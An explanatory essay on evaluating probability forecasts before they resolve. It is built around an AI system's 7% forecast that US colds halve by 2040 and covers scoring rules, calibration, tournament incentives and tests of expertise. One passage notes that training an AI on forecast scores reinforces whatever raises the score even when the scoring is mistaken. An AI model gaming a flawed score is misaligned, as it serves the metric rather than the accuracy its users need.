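# Judging forecasts and probability estimates before the questions resolve

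## What a probability forecast claims, and why it cannot be checked when it is made

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, as a number between 0 and 100%. Meteorologists publish such numbers for rain, prediction markets produce them as prices, and the website Metaculus collects them from thousands of people on topics such as elections and oil prices. Much of the interest in scoring forecasts outside meteorology goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts and waiting to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock's later work identified a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters.

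A probability forecast can be compared with the outcome only after the event has happened or failed to happen. This delay is a nuisance for a forecast about next month, but for a forecast about 2040 it means the comparison comes after everyone who needed the number has acted on it.

A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty. The blogger Scott Alexander tried an AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch and described the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander wanted to know its chances, so he asked the system how likely the US rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. The system, a language model inside a program that directs its web research, gave a probability of 7% after five minutes. It cited 212 sources and cost him $8.

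It also gave four reasons, which it described as a chain of requirements that must all hold. First, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed. Even the COVID lockdowns only modestly cut infections with rhinovirus, the most common cause. Second, the project's own timetable puts products on the market in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for late trials, approval and mass use, and the system called $500 million far too little for all that. Third, people may not bother with a regular nasal spray against a mild illness, and air cleaning is expensive to fit into old buildings. Fourth, the US keeps no routine count of colds across its population, so a fall of more than half might be hard to demonstrate even if it happened.

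Anyone can check parts of this reasoning. *Ending respiratory infections*, Intercept's launch announcement, gives much the same timetable, with the more ambitious products probably needing longer than five to seven years. But the complaint about money, one of the four reasons, rests partly on a misreading of the plan. The fund intends to carry two or more products through phase 2, the middle stage of clinical trials, and expects drug companies to take over from there. Finding this mistake does not establish whether the forecast should stay at 7% or rise to 8% or 12%.

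Alexander compared the forecast with two others. Preseen, a rival AI forecaster, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the ambiguous wording. He noted that the ideal test would be to wait until 2040.

### What a forecasting question has to settle

A forecasting question consists of an event, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. Resolution is the moment when those rules settle the answer, and the horizon is the time between the forecast and its resolution, here about fourteen years. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who read them differently are in effect answering different questions, and one of them will get a poor score through no fault of her own.

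Resolution criteria, which specify what counts as a yes, are harder to write than they look. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for the company's customers, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the robotaxi firm issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely whether its criteria came true. The question of whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 passes this test, while "Will the US decline as a world power?" does not.

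The precise question is rarely the one somebody wanted to ask. Alexander was curious about Intercept's prospects, but colds could halve for reasons unrelated to Intercept, and Intercept could get two good products through phase 2 without halving colds. The threshold also matters. Intercept is aiming for a preventative that stops more than 75% of symptomatic infections and that about 60% of people take. Together, those figures imply a direct cut of about 45%, just short of half, before counting the infections that protected people no longer pass on and whatever air cleaning adds. A question about a 40% fall might therefore deserve a noticeably different probability.

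Some questions never get an answer, even after their date passes. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when one of the question's assumptions turns out to be false; it scores neither. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. For questions written by their own system at FutureSearch, they estimated about 4%, based on a hand-checked sample of 100 in which three needed annulment. In all three the data source had failed, once because a US government shutdown meant the figures weren't collected. Those questions ran for about three months at most. Over longer periods, as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out, events have more time to make a question's meaning unclear, and the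 outlet that was supposed to report the answer may no longer exist.

The cold question is open to this problem, which affects what the 7% means. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the rate of colds really halves and a 50% chance, whether or not that happens, that anyone will be able to measure the rate. She should answer 5% if an unmeasured halving counts as No, but 10% if a missing measurement voids the question. Her view of medicine is the same in both cases, but the two answers span the human superforecaster's entire range.

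### What the number means

One way to read 7% is as a price. A forecaster who believes it should be equally willing to buy or sell, for seven cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if colds halve. Another way is as a frequency. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 7%, about seven in a hundred happen. On both readings, the number depends on what the forecaster knows at the time. Two people with different information can give 7% and 20% without either having made a mistake, and next year's trial results may change both estimates.

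The outcome in 2040 therefore will not show whether 7% was right. One event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If colds halve, something the forecaster thought unlikely will have happened, but if she is well calibrated, about seven in a hundred of the events she puts at 7% will happen. If colds don't halve, that is what she expected, but so did anyone who said 1% or 30%. Suppose a rival said 14%. If colds halve, the rival will have given the actual outcome twice as much probability as she did. If they don't, she will have given it 93% and the rival 86%, a ratio of about 1.08, so the result they both expect would be only weak evidence that her forecast was better.

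Bosse and colleagues describe the outcome as a single draw from a distribution, and note that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%. By a rough calculation that requires a gap of at least two standard errors, separating 70% from 60% takes about 80 independent questions, and separating 7% from 10% takes nearly 300. Nobody has 300 independent questions about halving the common cold, so any such test has to pool this forecast with others on different subjects, which makes it a test of the forecaster rather than of this forecast.

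Publishing a forecast can also affect the outcome. If donors read "7%" and put their money elsewhere, the forecast will have partly caused the failure in 2040. Metaculus tries to avoid questions where a harmful effect of this kind is likely, though according to its guidelines such effects are often difficult to assess.

### Judging what, and for what purpose

Someone who asks whether 7% is any good may be asking about the number itself, about FutureSearch's system across everything it forecasts, or about the method of having a language model research a question and then state a probability. Evidence about one of these carries over to the others only in part, because a forecaster with an excellent record can still misread a question badly and a careless one can arrive at a sensible number. Bosse and colleagues, for instance, tested a method when they had an AI forecaster break questions into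 sub-questions. Its average Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, improved from 0.141 to 0.132. That is a reason to use sub-questions in general, but it doesn't establish whether they helped or hurt on any particular question.

How good the evidence must be depends on what it is for. A donor deciding whether to support Intercept may need very little precision. Intercept puts the productivity lost to respiratory illness at roughly $600 billion a year worldwide, over a thousand times the size of its fund. She might therefore give whether the chance of success was 5% or 10%, and would care only if it were closer to one in ten thousand. A tournament organiser who pays or ranks forecasters needs a check that is harder to game, because contestants will study the scoring rule, and some will flatter the judge or copy the crowd if that scores better than honest work. Training an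 AI system on its forecasts is more demanding still. It requires thousands of scores soon after the forecasts are made, and it reinforces whatever raises the score, even when the scoring is mistaken. A rough check that is good enough for the donor could be useless, or harmful, as a training signal.

### Questions with no timely answer

The cold question will resolve one day, unless the measurement problem prevents it, but only after a long delay. The same is true of most forecasts about climate, demography or the long-run course of technology. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes "slow accuracy feedback" in the study of threats to humanity's survival, and the difficulty of finding nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones. Forecasts of human extinction also could not be scored if extinction occurred, because nobody would be left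 to score them.

Other questions never resolve. For example, no one can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 under a mask mandate that the government did not impose. A policy's effect on deaths is the difference between the death tolls with and without it, and only one of those can ever be observed.

Subtracting a forecast of deaths without a mask mandate from a forecast of deaths with one can give the wrong estimate of the mandate's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that mandates may lower deaths, but high deaths also make mandates more likely, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives can still predict more deaths given a mandate. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a severe and a mild pandemic are equally likely. The severe one kills 600,000 people without a mandate and 500,000 with one, while the mild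 one kills 200,000 without a mandate and 150,000 with one. The government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The expected toll is then 0.8 × 500,000 + 0.2 × 150,000 = 430,000 given a mandate and 0.2 × 600,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 280,000 given no mandate. The forecast is 150,000 deaths higher with a mandate, even though the mandate saves lives in both pandemics.

Karger and colleagues propose asking instead about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else held equal. Policymakers need an answer to that question, but if nobody adopts the policy, no event can settle it. FutureSearch makes the same distinction in its product. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends ordinary conditional forecasts for conditions outside the user's control and a separate function for the user's own choices, because the effect of a choice is a causal question.

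Conditional forecasts are harder still to check, because a forecast is never scored if its condition is not met. Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs* gives an example involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft's search engine Bing. The Metaculus community gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would be below $1 trillion by 2025 if Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores the 44% and annuls the 56%, however well reasoned either was. Likewise, if a warning persuades decision-makers to drop a plan, nobody can test whether the warning was right.

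### Why a forecast is unlike a proof

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 makes 8,051 takes one multiplication. A mathematician can follow a proof she could never have found. A programmer can test code she did not write, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Bosse and colleagues relied on this gap to write their forecasting questions. Their system drafted 14,073 questions, other AI agents checked them for ambiguity and similar faults, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

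Checking an answer to one of these questions becomes easier than producing it only once the question resolves. After the dates had passed, a human expert who carefully settled a sample of the questions needed an average of 13 minutes for each. Before the date, checking can take longer than forecasting. At ten minutes per source, a person would need about 35 hours to read the 212 sources behind the 7% forecast, while the machine that cited them took five minutes. She would then know whether the sources support the statements in the rationale, the written reasoning that accompanies a forecast. She would still have to judge whether those statements justify a forecast of 7% rather than 3% or 15%, and the rationale provides no check on that step comparable to multiplying the factors of 8,051. Whether she can make that judgment without in effect making the forecast again herself is disputed.

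Four kinds of evidence are still available in 2026. A reader can examine the reasoning, though Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification. She can test consistency by asking the same system for related probabilities: a fall in colds of at least 50% by 2040 cannot be more likely than a fall of at least 25%. She can look for agreement between forecasters, as Alexander did with Preseen and his superforecaster, though forecasters who read the same sources may make the same error. She can also consult track records, which cover only questions short enough to have resolved already. AI models have likely drawn level with superforecasters on these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

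## Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Glenn Brier published the most widely used rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that and the stated probability. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some papers, including *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019), double these figures.

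The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is again better. Suppose one forecaster gives 7% to a halving of colds by 2040 and another gives 20%:

| Forecast | Brier, if it fails | Brier, if it happens | Log, if it fails | Log, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.0049 | 0.8649 | 0.073 | 2.659 |
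| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.609 |

Under both rules the 7% forecast does better if colds don't halve and the 20% forecast does better if they do.

### Why the best report is the honest one

A scoring rule is not much use if forecasters can expect a better score by misstating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. She expects a Brier score of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which comes to

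q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gets the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If an organiser scored forecasts by the distance between probability and outcome, without squaring it, a forecaster who believes q and reports p would have an expected score of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q). If she believes 7%, that is 0.07 + 0.86p, which is lowest at p = 0, so she should report 0%. Anyone who believes an event is more likely than not should report 100%.

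The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. For a forecast p and a true chance q, its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q. But two strictly proper rules can rank mistaken forecasters differently. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 0.01%. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's error adds 0.0016 to her expected penalty, and the second's adds only 0.0001. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 0.025 and the second about 0.036. The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points, so it changes little between forecasts of one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, though that difference may matter most for a rare catastrophe.

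The term q(1 − q) is the lowest expected score possible, even for a forecaster who knows the probability exactly. It is 0.25 for a question at 50% and 0.0651 for one at 7%, so average scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. This difference also gives forecasters a reason to avoid uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants to keep an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will make her average worse, whatever the outcome.

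### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score reflects both calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and discrimination, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that will happen from events that won't. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the difference with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day, and it rains on half of those days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

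A formula published by Murphy in 1973 splits the score accordingly. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review it and extend it. First, group together all forecasts that state the same probability. Call that probability f, the share of the group's events that happened d, and the share of all events that happened D. Then

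average Brier score = D(1 − D) + average of (f − d)² − average of (d − D)²,

where the averages run over all forecasts. The three terms are uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination. (Merkle and Hartman count Yes and No separately, so on yes/no questions their figures are twice as large.)

In an invented record of 100 questions, a forecaster said 10% on 60 of them, and 12 of those events happened. She said 60% on the other 40, and 28 happened. Overall, 40 of the 100 events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both of her probabilities were ten percentage points too low, so the miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. The discrimination is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.06. Her Brier score is therefore 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.06 = 0.19. Perfect calibration would have improved it only to 0.18, so most of her room for improvement was in discrimination.

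For some forecasters, miscalibration is the larger problem. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but only 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and only 12% came true. A forecaster who said exactly 65% each time, with the optimists' results, would have scored 0.38, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

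Few forecasters use the same number often enough to estimate the decomposition directly, so analysts round the forecasts into bins, which biases the estimates. The decomposition also assumes that all the questions concern the same kind of event. A base rate for rainy days is meaningful, but Merkle and Hartman point out that a base rate across elections, stock prices and epidemics depends on which answer the organiser happened to list first. Rewording "Will inflation exceed 3%?" as "Will inflation stay at or below 3%?" can change the calibration and discrimination figures, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging over many ways of pairing up the answers.

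### How many outcomes it takes

One resolved question says very little about which forecaster is better. If colds don't halve, the 7% forecast beats the 20% forecast by 0.04 − 0.0049 = 0.0351. If they do, it loses by 0.8649 − 0.64 = 0.2249. Suppose 7% is the true rate, and that the two forecasters give the same pair of numbers on many independent questions with that rate. The average advantage of the 7% forecast is then

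0.93 × 0.0351 − 0.07 × 0.2249 = 0.0169,

which is (0.20 − 0.07)², as the proof of propriety implies. The advantage on any single question takes one of two values that lie 0.26 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.26 × √(0.07 × 0.93), or about 0.0663. Over n questions the standard error of the average is 0.0663/√n. For 0.0169 to equal two standard errors, √n must be about 7.85, and n about 62.

Even with 62 questions, the observed advantage will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of a clear result to 80% takes about 125 questions. After ten questions, there is a 15% chance that the worse forecaster is ahead, because two events out of ten are enough to put her there. Closer forecasts need far more questions, and separating 7% from 10% by their scores takes nearly 1,200. That is four times the earlier figure of nearly 300, which only required the observed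 frequency to stay clear of 10%. A comparison of scores depends on whether the frequency falls above or below the midpoint, 8.5%, which is half as far from 7% as 10% is.

A weather forecaster gets 62 outcomes in about two months, though even these are not fully independent. Someone who forecasts fourteen years ahead will see only two or three sets of results in a career. She could make 62 forecasts about 2040 today, but their outcomes would not be independent either. Questions about colds, flu vaccines and life expectancy all depend on progress in medical research, and a world war or a sudden advance in technology would affect most of the 62 outcomes at once.

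Correlation between results can greatly reduce how much information a set of questions provides. If the results of any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 60 questions carry less information than nine independent ones, and no number of questions carries more than ten would. Updating the same forecast every day adds little information, since all the updates share one outcome.

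### How prizes undo the scoring rule

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, guarantees honest reports only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. If there is a prize for first place, she wants to beat her rivals, and an honest report may not give her the best chance of doing so. Suppose ten rivals all say 30% on a single question and she agrees with them. If she also says 30%, all eleven share first place. If she says 29%, she wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 70% chance.

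Sempere and Lawsen measured the effect by simulating tournaments on questions with numerical answers, under Metaculus's scoring rule. One player knew the exact distribution from which each answer would be drawn, and competed against 30 less accurate players on five questions. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once the tournament had about ten questions.

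One simulation ran a tournament of ten yes/no questions 10,000 times with 35 players. Some of the skilled players took their answer closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. These players reached the top five most often. Honest players of the same skill got there least often, behind even a group of unskilled forecasters, whose large errors sometimes improved their scores by luck. A short tournament with a few large prizes therefore tends to select risk-takers, and an organiser who recruits experts from its winners may be recruiting the wrong people.

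Sempere and Lawsen also found a fault in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, and if the question resolved early it averaged over only those days. Consider an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year and resolves No. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

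0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The forecaster's expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 74%, although she believes the probability is 10%. If the event happens early, her forecast counts in full, but if it doesn't, the mistaken 74% is averaged with fifty weeks of correct 0% forecasts. Weighting the forecast by its share of the planned year in both cases makes 10% the best report again. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. It had raised the problem during the original US government tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction.

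For contests that give prizes to the top places, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that any improvement in a forecaster's expected score raises their chance of winning. The number of tickets is difficult to set, because forecasters have little reason to work hard if a better score earns only a few more, and the contest is again close to winner-take-all if it earns a great many more. Using more questions also helps, but not when the questions take decades to resolve.

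Competition also makes it harder to judge forecasts by their reasoning, because a player who explains her reasoning helps her rivals. When Sempere and Lawsen looked at the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, nine had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they had forecast. Competitors also have an incentive to copy the crowd. If they are scored against the average of other players, repeating the crowd's forecast is always at least as good as not forecasting, even for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

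### Passing a test without knowing the subject

Scores can rank forecasters, but a proper score alone can't show a client with only one forecaster whether that forecaster knows anything. An average Brier score of 0.19 might come from perfect knowledge of hard questions or careless work on easy ones, and the client can't tell which without knowing the true probabilities. A calibration test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, but passing one doesn't prove knowledge either. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass on any sequence of rainy and dry days if she chooses her forecasts partly at random.

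*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple recipe for calibrated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. She has said 40% on ten days, and it rained on six of them, two more than her forecasts implied. She has said 50% on ten other days, and it rained on three, two fewer than implied. Today she tosses a coin and says 40% if it lands heads and 50% if it lands tails. If it rains, saying 40% would increase the first error, while saying 50% would reduce the second. If it stays dry, each forecast would have the opposite effect.

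Foster and Hart track whether a forecaster's record is getting worse by multiplying the past excess of rainy days at the chosen forecast by the new error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. A positive product means the record is getting worse. Suppose a forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasting a 40% and a 50% chance of rain. So far, there have been 2 more rainy days than predicted at 40% and 2 fewer at 50%. If it rains, the average product is ½(2 × 0.6) + ½(−2 × 0.5) = 0.1. If it stays dry, the average is ½(2 × −0.4) + ½(−2 × −0.5) = 0.1. If she had simply forecast 40%, rain would have made the product 1.2.

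In general, she looks for two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the upper one, and weights the coin so that the two errors balance. If some forecast has no error, she uses that. One of these options is always available, because it can't rain too seldom on days given 0% or too often on days given 100%. A slight variant guarantees that in the long run her average calibration error will be no more than half the step between forecasts, which is five percentage points here and would be half a point with steps of 1%.

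She needs the coin because any fixed method would fail if it rained exactly when her forecast was below 50%. Every day given a low probability would then be wet, and every other day dry. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because it only repairs the past record. It also needs each outcome before the next forecast, so nobody could use it on sixty simultaneous questions about 2040.

Foster and Hart say that a human forecaster's good calibration chart should not surprise anyone, because good calibration is easy to achieve, but they don't claim that superforecasters hedge in this way. They also note that Brier scores measure more than calibration.

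Designing a better test does not solve the problem for a very wide class of tests, as Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003. The 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra sets out the argument, which applies to any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, conventionally called Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster wins if she passes.

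Suppose first that Nature has to announce in advance how it will choose the weather, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the true probability of rain each day and report it, so she passes at least 95% of the time. This is true for every method Nature could announce, because a lottery over weather patterns is itself a probability distribution. The minimax theorem, a basic result on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that it makes no difference who has to commit first. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that passes at least 95% of the time against every possible sequence of weather, and she can use it without knowing anything about Nature's method.

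The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Keeping the test secret does not help if she knows which tests are possible, because a random mixture of such tests is itself a test of the same kind. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests that may run indefinitely before passing anyone, provided they fail bad forecasters in finite time and use only the forecasts actually made. Shmaya (2008) removed the finite-time requirement.

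### Ways around the impossibility

Each way around these theorems drops one of their assumptions. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni drop the assumption that a test can use only the forecasts actually made. Their expert must hand over a complete theory at the start, including what she would forecast after every possible history, and a test that uses the whole theory can resist manipulation. But according to Foster and Vohra's survey, tests of this kind that fail bad forecasters in finite time may take an extremely long time to do so.

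Another approach limits what the forecaster can compute. The minimax argument proves that a winning strategy exists, but it may be too hard for any real person or machine to find. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving hard computational problems. The test treats the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by its factors, and fails anyone who does not give high probability to correct factorisations when they occur. Checking a factorisation takes only multiplication, but a forecaster who doesn't know how the sequence is generated would have to factor large numbers herself, and nobody has found a fast general method for doing that on ordinary computers.

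This solution depends on a test and a sequence built for the purpose, and real events don't take the form of factoring problems. The limit on computation does not help with calibration tests, because researchers have found a fast way to manipulate every one of them, as *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes.

A tester can also drop the requirement that every true expert pass. In Stewart's work on Bayesian testing, the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a real expert. Effective tests then generally exist, though the tester must already know something about the subject. That is easy for the weather, but a tester with firm beliefs about which theories of the next fifty years are plausible may fail an expert who disagrees with her. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract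 whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines whether informed experts will accept terms that uninformed ones refuse.

Comparing rival forecasters is the most practical reply. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on reputation can identify which one, within a fixed time and without any prior knowledge of the subject. The test can be understood as a ratio of likelihoods, where each expert's likelihood is the product of the probabilities she gave to what actually happened. If the first expert forecasts 7% for each event and the second 20%, each event that fails to happen multiplies the ratio of the first expert's likelihood to the second's by 0.93/0.80 = 1.16, and each one that happens multiplies it by 0.07/0.20 = 0.35. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the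 two experts' total logarithmic scores.

If the expert who says 7% has the probabilities right, the ratio in favour of her rival has an expected multiplier of 0.93 × (0.80/0.93) + 0.07 × (0.20/0.07) = 1 on every question. The rival can get ahead by luck but can't expect to, and the chance that the rival ever leads by a factor of 20 is at most one in twenty. Randomizing forecasts doesn't improve the rival's chances, because the other expert is giving the correct probabilities. How fast the informed expert pulls ahead depends on how much their forecasts differ and how many questions resolve, so a small sample is still a problem.

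*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) compares experts using a test called cross-calibration. The test checks each expert separately for each combination of forecasts, such as the days when one gives a 70% chance of rain and the other 40%. If it rains on 70% of those days, the expert who said 40% fails, even if her record looks good on its own. An expert who knows the true process always passes, and one who doesn't fails for all but a small set of true processes. The set is small in a topological sense, which does not mean it is improbable.

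Both guarantees that one expert will be identified as informed hold only if an informed expert is present. Foster and Vohra's survey cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni for the case where none of the experts knows the truth. Each of them can still produce forecasts that pass a test meant to select an informed expert, without coordinating with the others and however events turn out.

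## Whether checking the reasoning is easier than making the forecast

Nobody can score the 7% forecast for colds until 2040, so anyone judging it now has to start with the reasons behind it. One argument is that checking those reasons fully takes about as much work as making a new forecast. A forecast combines many considerations, and the flaw that ruins it may be one the forecaster left out. The rationale won't show that omission, so a reader can find it only by doing the same kind of search the forecaster did. The reader also can't separately test, before the outcome is known, how much weight each consideration deserved. If so, a reader who couldn't have made the forecast couldn't fully check it either.

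### Weights and omissions in the cold forecast

In its summary, FutureSearch's system gave no probability for any of the four requirements: the treatments work, they reach the market in time, enough people use them, and somebody can measure the fall. To use invented numbers, if the requirements were independent and each had a 51% chance, the chance of meeting all four would be about 7%. At 65% each, it would be about 18%.

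A reader of the rationale probably could not tell whether 51% or 65% was the better forecast. By the rough two-standard-error calculation used earlier for calibration, separating them takes about fifty comparable cases. There may be fifty past drug trials to compare, but there are unlikely to be fifty trials of nasal sprays against a mild illness. The rationale supports pessimism with evidence such as a 2025 randomised trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light made no significant difference to infections, but the same evidence would seem compatible with a forecast of 40%, 51% or 65%.

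Splitting the chain into more steps doesn't solve this. Eight steps at 72% each also give about 7%, and at 81% each they give nearly 19%, so an error of nine points per step now has about the same effect as an error of fourteen points did with four steps. Errors can cancel. If the right figures were 65% for two of the four steps and 40% for the other two, the answer would still be about 7%, although all four original estimates were wrong. But errors won't cancel this way if the forecaster is too pessimistic about medical research in general, because the estimates will all be too low.

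The summary printed by Astral Codex Ten ends with an example of the omission problem. It describes halving colds in fourteen years as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", but the system gave no probability for such an acceleration. Suppose the 7% assumes that none occurs. If there is a 20% chance that AI speeds up medicine enough to raise the odds to 30% (both figures invented), the forecast should be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 12%. This mistake is easy to make with a chain of requirements, because the chain lists the ways one plan can fail and leaves out other routes to the same result. The mention of AI acceleration makes this omission possible to spot, but most omissions leave no such clue.

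### What is cheaper to check

Some checks take much less work than forecasting. A reader can check the resolution criteria to see whether the measurement requirement counts. If it doesn't, the three remaining steps, at 51% each, multiply to 13%. A reader can also question the comparison cases, such as whether fifty years of failed vaccines are good evidence about a nasal spray that isn't a vaccine.

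Checking all 212 sources would take about 35 hours, but a sample may be enough. A reader could check 20 sources, picked at random, in a little over three hours. If all 20 support the claims they accompany, she can be 95% confident that no more than about one in seven of the full set would fail the same check. This would not reveal any sources the system failed to find.

Refuting a forecast can also be easier than confirming it, since one missed fact may be enough. If Intercept had closed down last month and the rationale didn't mention it, a reader could send the forecast back without examining the other reasons. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* claims more broadly that correcting a flawed model is much easier than generating one's own. It suggests borrowing another forecaster's decomposition and filling in one's own probabilities. A reader could do that with the four requirements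 in a few minutes. Her number would be partly independent of the system's, but it would also leave out the effect of AI on medicine, because both numbers would rest on the same decomposition.

Even if a full check takes as much work as a new forecast, that matters less when new forecasts are cheap. De Neufville (2026), a professional forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week. A human reader can't work that fast, but she can pay another $8 to have a second system search again. She still needs the second system to find what the first one missed, and a way to decide between them when they disagree.

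### Checking by reading and checking by searching

The closest test of these two kinds of checking comes from a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, had it research each question ten separate times and then tried several ways of turning ten forecasts into one. On a set of ForecastBench questions, the Brier scores were:

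| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model reads the ten forecasts and picks the best | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Simple average, with no reading at all | 0.1140 |
| A model searches for facts to settle the disagreements | 0.1125 |

A forecast chosen at random from the ten scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, so picking one by reading them brought roughly no benefit. The reading model tended to give too much weight to outliers. Only the model that could look things up beat the plain average, by just over 1%.

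Searching may explain only part of that result. The searching model's answer replaced the average only when the model reported high confidence in its change, while the model that wrote its own forecast from reading had to replace the average every time. The reading model might also have done better if it could have kept the average when its confidence was low. The searching model also started from points on which the ten forecasts disagreed, which gave it little help in finding a fact that all ten had missed.

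Another of their results supports the view that most of the work of forecasting is searching for information. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within two weeks, the whole system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better). The score without search is worse than answering 50% every time. These questions were about current events, where last week's news matters a lot. A forecast about 2040 depends less on recent news and more on the weights.

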